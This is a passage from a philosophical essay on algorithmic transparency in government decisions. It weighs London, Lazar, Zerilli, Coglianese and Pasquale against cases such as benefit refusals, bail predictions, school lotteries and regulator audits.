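Most patients would choose a treatment that nobody can explain over one that doctors understand if the unexplained one worked better. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London supported this point with examples from medicine. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood was still uncertain. Confident explanations have also sometimes done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

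London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients enough to offset the loss of accuracy. He wants regulators to limit each medical system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

This helps the council less than it might hope, because London asks for evidence that decisions are right, and a proof that the council followed its rule isn't evidence of that. A council that took his advice would publish the results of spot checks on its refusals. A machine check could support those results by proving that the rule in use is the one the council tested.

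Lazar replies that medicine has three features that are often missing when governments use software on people. Researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. A patient can also usually refuse the treatment or see someone else, but a defendant facing detention can't. A judge who detains a defendant because software predicts he will be arrested again never learns whether the prediction was right.

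Courts do find out what happens to the defendants they release, and researchers can compare lenient judges with strict ones, so Lazar somewhat overstates this last difficulty when he suggests that such predictions may have no ground truth at all. But these methods give error rates for groups. A jailed defendant can't use them to find out whether the prediction about him was wrong, and unlike the patient, he never agreed to take that risk.

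London's view has critics even within medicine. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretable systems on the grounds that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate systems they cannot interpret.

### Do people ask too much of machines?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold software to a standard they don't apply to one another. An applicant's scruffy appearance may sway a loan officer, who then sincerely cites the applicant's savings as the reason. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning as two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.

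Some psychologists share the suspicion. In a digest for the British Psychological Society, Emma Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute our special worry about algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how people decide.

Hill's second premise is easier to doubt. If officials and software are equally hard to understand, people may have reason to demand more of both, and the demand is often easier to meet for software. A program can process the same application a thousand times with one detail changed, but a loan officer can't forget what the applicant looked like and decide again. A single program may also decide every case in a country, so a hidden fault in it would do more damage than one official's prejudice. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard for some situations.

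Lazar adds that an institution can report its procedure and evidence without knowing anyone's private motives. The council therefore still has to say which record it used, even if it can't know what a human official was thinking.

Zerilli and colleagues favour some form of right to explanation. They want explanations that identify what mattered most in a few sentences, at the level of everyday practical reasoning, and they object to demands for a model's inner workings. Like a printout of a neural network, Ms A's file fails that standard because it doesn't explain the decision in everyday terms.

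In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) make a comparable argument about American law. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires government to explain why. They conclude that neither requires anything close to total transparency, and that an agency using machine learning can give adequate reasons by explaining the algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

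A finding about what the law demands can't settle what governments owe people morally, but it is a reason not to assume that every calculation too complex to follow is unlawful. It doesn't help the council much, because an agency explains purpose, design and basic functioning in words, and the council has told Ms A nothing about how its rule works. Like London and Zerilli's group, Coglianese and Lehr ask for less explanation than Lazar or Vredenburgh might, but none of them defends an account that nobody can read.

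### Five decisions

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, an essay for the Australian legal blog AUSPUBLAW, Pasquale (2025) accepts that some decisions hardly need explaining. If a camera films a driver passing a red light, a simple description of the scene is enough. Someone applying online for a fishing licence can also do without full reasons, because little depends on the answer. Pasquale adds the condition that the person must be able to appeal to a human being within a reasonable time and distance. He thinks such simple, low-stakes cases are relatively rare.

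The need for a readable explanation depends on the stakes and on what is open to dispute. People may contest the facts, the rule, or a judgment that the rule leaves to an official, but a sound checker can establish only whether the calculation was right.

| Decision | Who is owed the account | What people may dispute | What they lose if nobody can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light fine | The driver | Mostly fact | Little, if the driver can watch the film |
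| Housing benefit refusal | The claimant and her adviser | Fact and rule | The chance to spot a wrong record and to plan |
| Prison or deportation | The person, the court and the public | Fact, rule and discretion | Any real chance to answer the case |
| Lottery for school places | Every family that applied | Fact and the rules on priority | Little about the draw, but the reasons for the priorities |
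| Firm's proof that it ran an agreed test | The regulator, on behalf of the public | Whether the firm ran the test, and whether it was a good test | Little about the run, but any understanding of what the test misses |

The film makes the red-light case easy because the driver understands it at once and can reply that the car in it has her number plate but is the wrong colour. If she received only a proof that approved software had detected an offence, she could not make that reply, even though the software could have correctly read a copied plate. A digital signature on the film would also help by showing that nobody had altered the recording. A driver who moved forward to let an ambulance pass needs more than the film, which is why Pasquale's condition about appeals matters. The city should also explain to residents how it sets its amber lights, because every film would still be genuine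 if it shortened them to collect more fines.

Ms A loses far more from the refusal than she would from a fine, and the law may entitle her to the benefit. Vredenburgh's argument would rule out an opaque procedure here, and she cites welfare caseworkers as an example of where human experts are most valuable. Pasquale's main example is also a benefits office. Nevada planned to have an AI system recommend rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, with a human referee reviewing each one. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Experts warned that a court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so it might be unable to overturn an error that a hurried referee approved. Proving that the recommendation came from the approved system would not correct an error in the hearing transcript.

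Ms A likewise needs to see the facts in time to correct them. One sentence about the lodger might settle her case, but to dispute the rule itself she would also need the council's reasons for it.

The case for an explanation that people can understand is strongest when the state imprisons or deports someone. Suppose software puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 20%, and a perfect proof shows that the approved model produced this figure from his file. He may say that one of the convictions in it belongs to another man. His lawyer may object that the model counts arrests that never led to a charge. The judge must also decide whether a 20% risk justifies custody, knowing that if the figure is accurate, four out of five people with that score would not reoffend. A checker could confirm that 20% is above a threshold, but a person has to defend the threshold and decide whether to make an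 exception for this man.

Some Australian law requires a particular person to do such weighing. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider statements from Aboriginal women about land they held sacred. He relied on a summary, and the judges said he had to apply his own mind to what the women had written. Pasquale concedes that a minister can't always read everything, citing an immigration case with over 700 pages of submissions, but thinks the minister must at least consider the core arguments. He extends this to AI partly on the grounds that language models only predict words and have never felt hardship. That is a disputable basis for such an important rule. A stronger one is that a minister has to defend a deportation to the person's lawyers and can lose office over a bad one, so the minister should know the reasons for it.

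Secrecy may change who receives the reasons for a decision. If a deportation rests on intelligence that the person facing it is not allowed to see, somebody independent still has to read it and argue on that person's behalf.

If a school allocates places by lottery and a family asks why their daughter didn't get one, the only true answer is that her number wasn't drawn. A machine check is better than an explanation here. The school can draw its random numbers in the way Kroll and colleagues proposed for the American visa lottery, and let every parent confirm the winners on a phone.

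The rules about who goes first do need reasons. Suppose 90 children apply for 30 places, and the school first admits the 12 with a sibling there. The other 78 compete for 18 places, so each has a 23% chance, compared with 33% in a draw among all 90. Parents of an only child may think this unfair, and a proof that the draw was random has no bearing on their complaint.

A school lottery draw that parents can follow without a phone also has some merit. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. A school lottery matters less than an election, but drawing numbered balls from a glass drum would meet the same standard and cost very little.

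The firm that proves to a regulator that it ran an agreed test is in a very different position from Ms A. The firm and the regulator both employ experts, and both knew the terms beforehand. Lechterman borrows the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between agent and forensic accountability. In agent accountability, one party reports to another under the terms of their relationship, such as an employment contract. In forensic accountability, people answer for wrongdoing under general legal or moral standards, whether or not they have a contract with anyone. The firm's report to the regulator resembles agent accountability. If the agreed claim is that a certain model scored at least 95 on a certain test, a sound proof gives the regulator what it asked for, and a written description of the run would be weaker evidence.

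The public doesn't need to follow the proof either. Huang and Grote describe a division of labour in which experts establish that a system is reliable and everyone else is entitled to assurance that the experts have done so properly. But the regulator's staff must understand the test well enough to explain why they chose it. People later injured by the product never agreed to its terms, and they may ask why the firm sold something with a fault that the test wasn't designed to find. The proof doesn't contain the answer, so the firm will have to explain itself in words.
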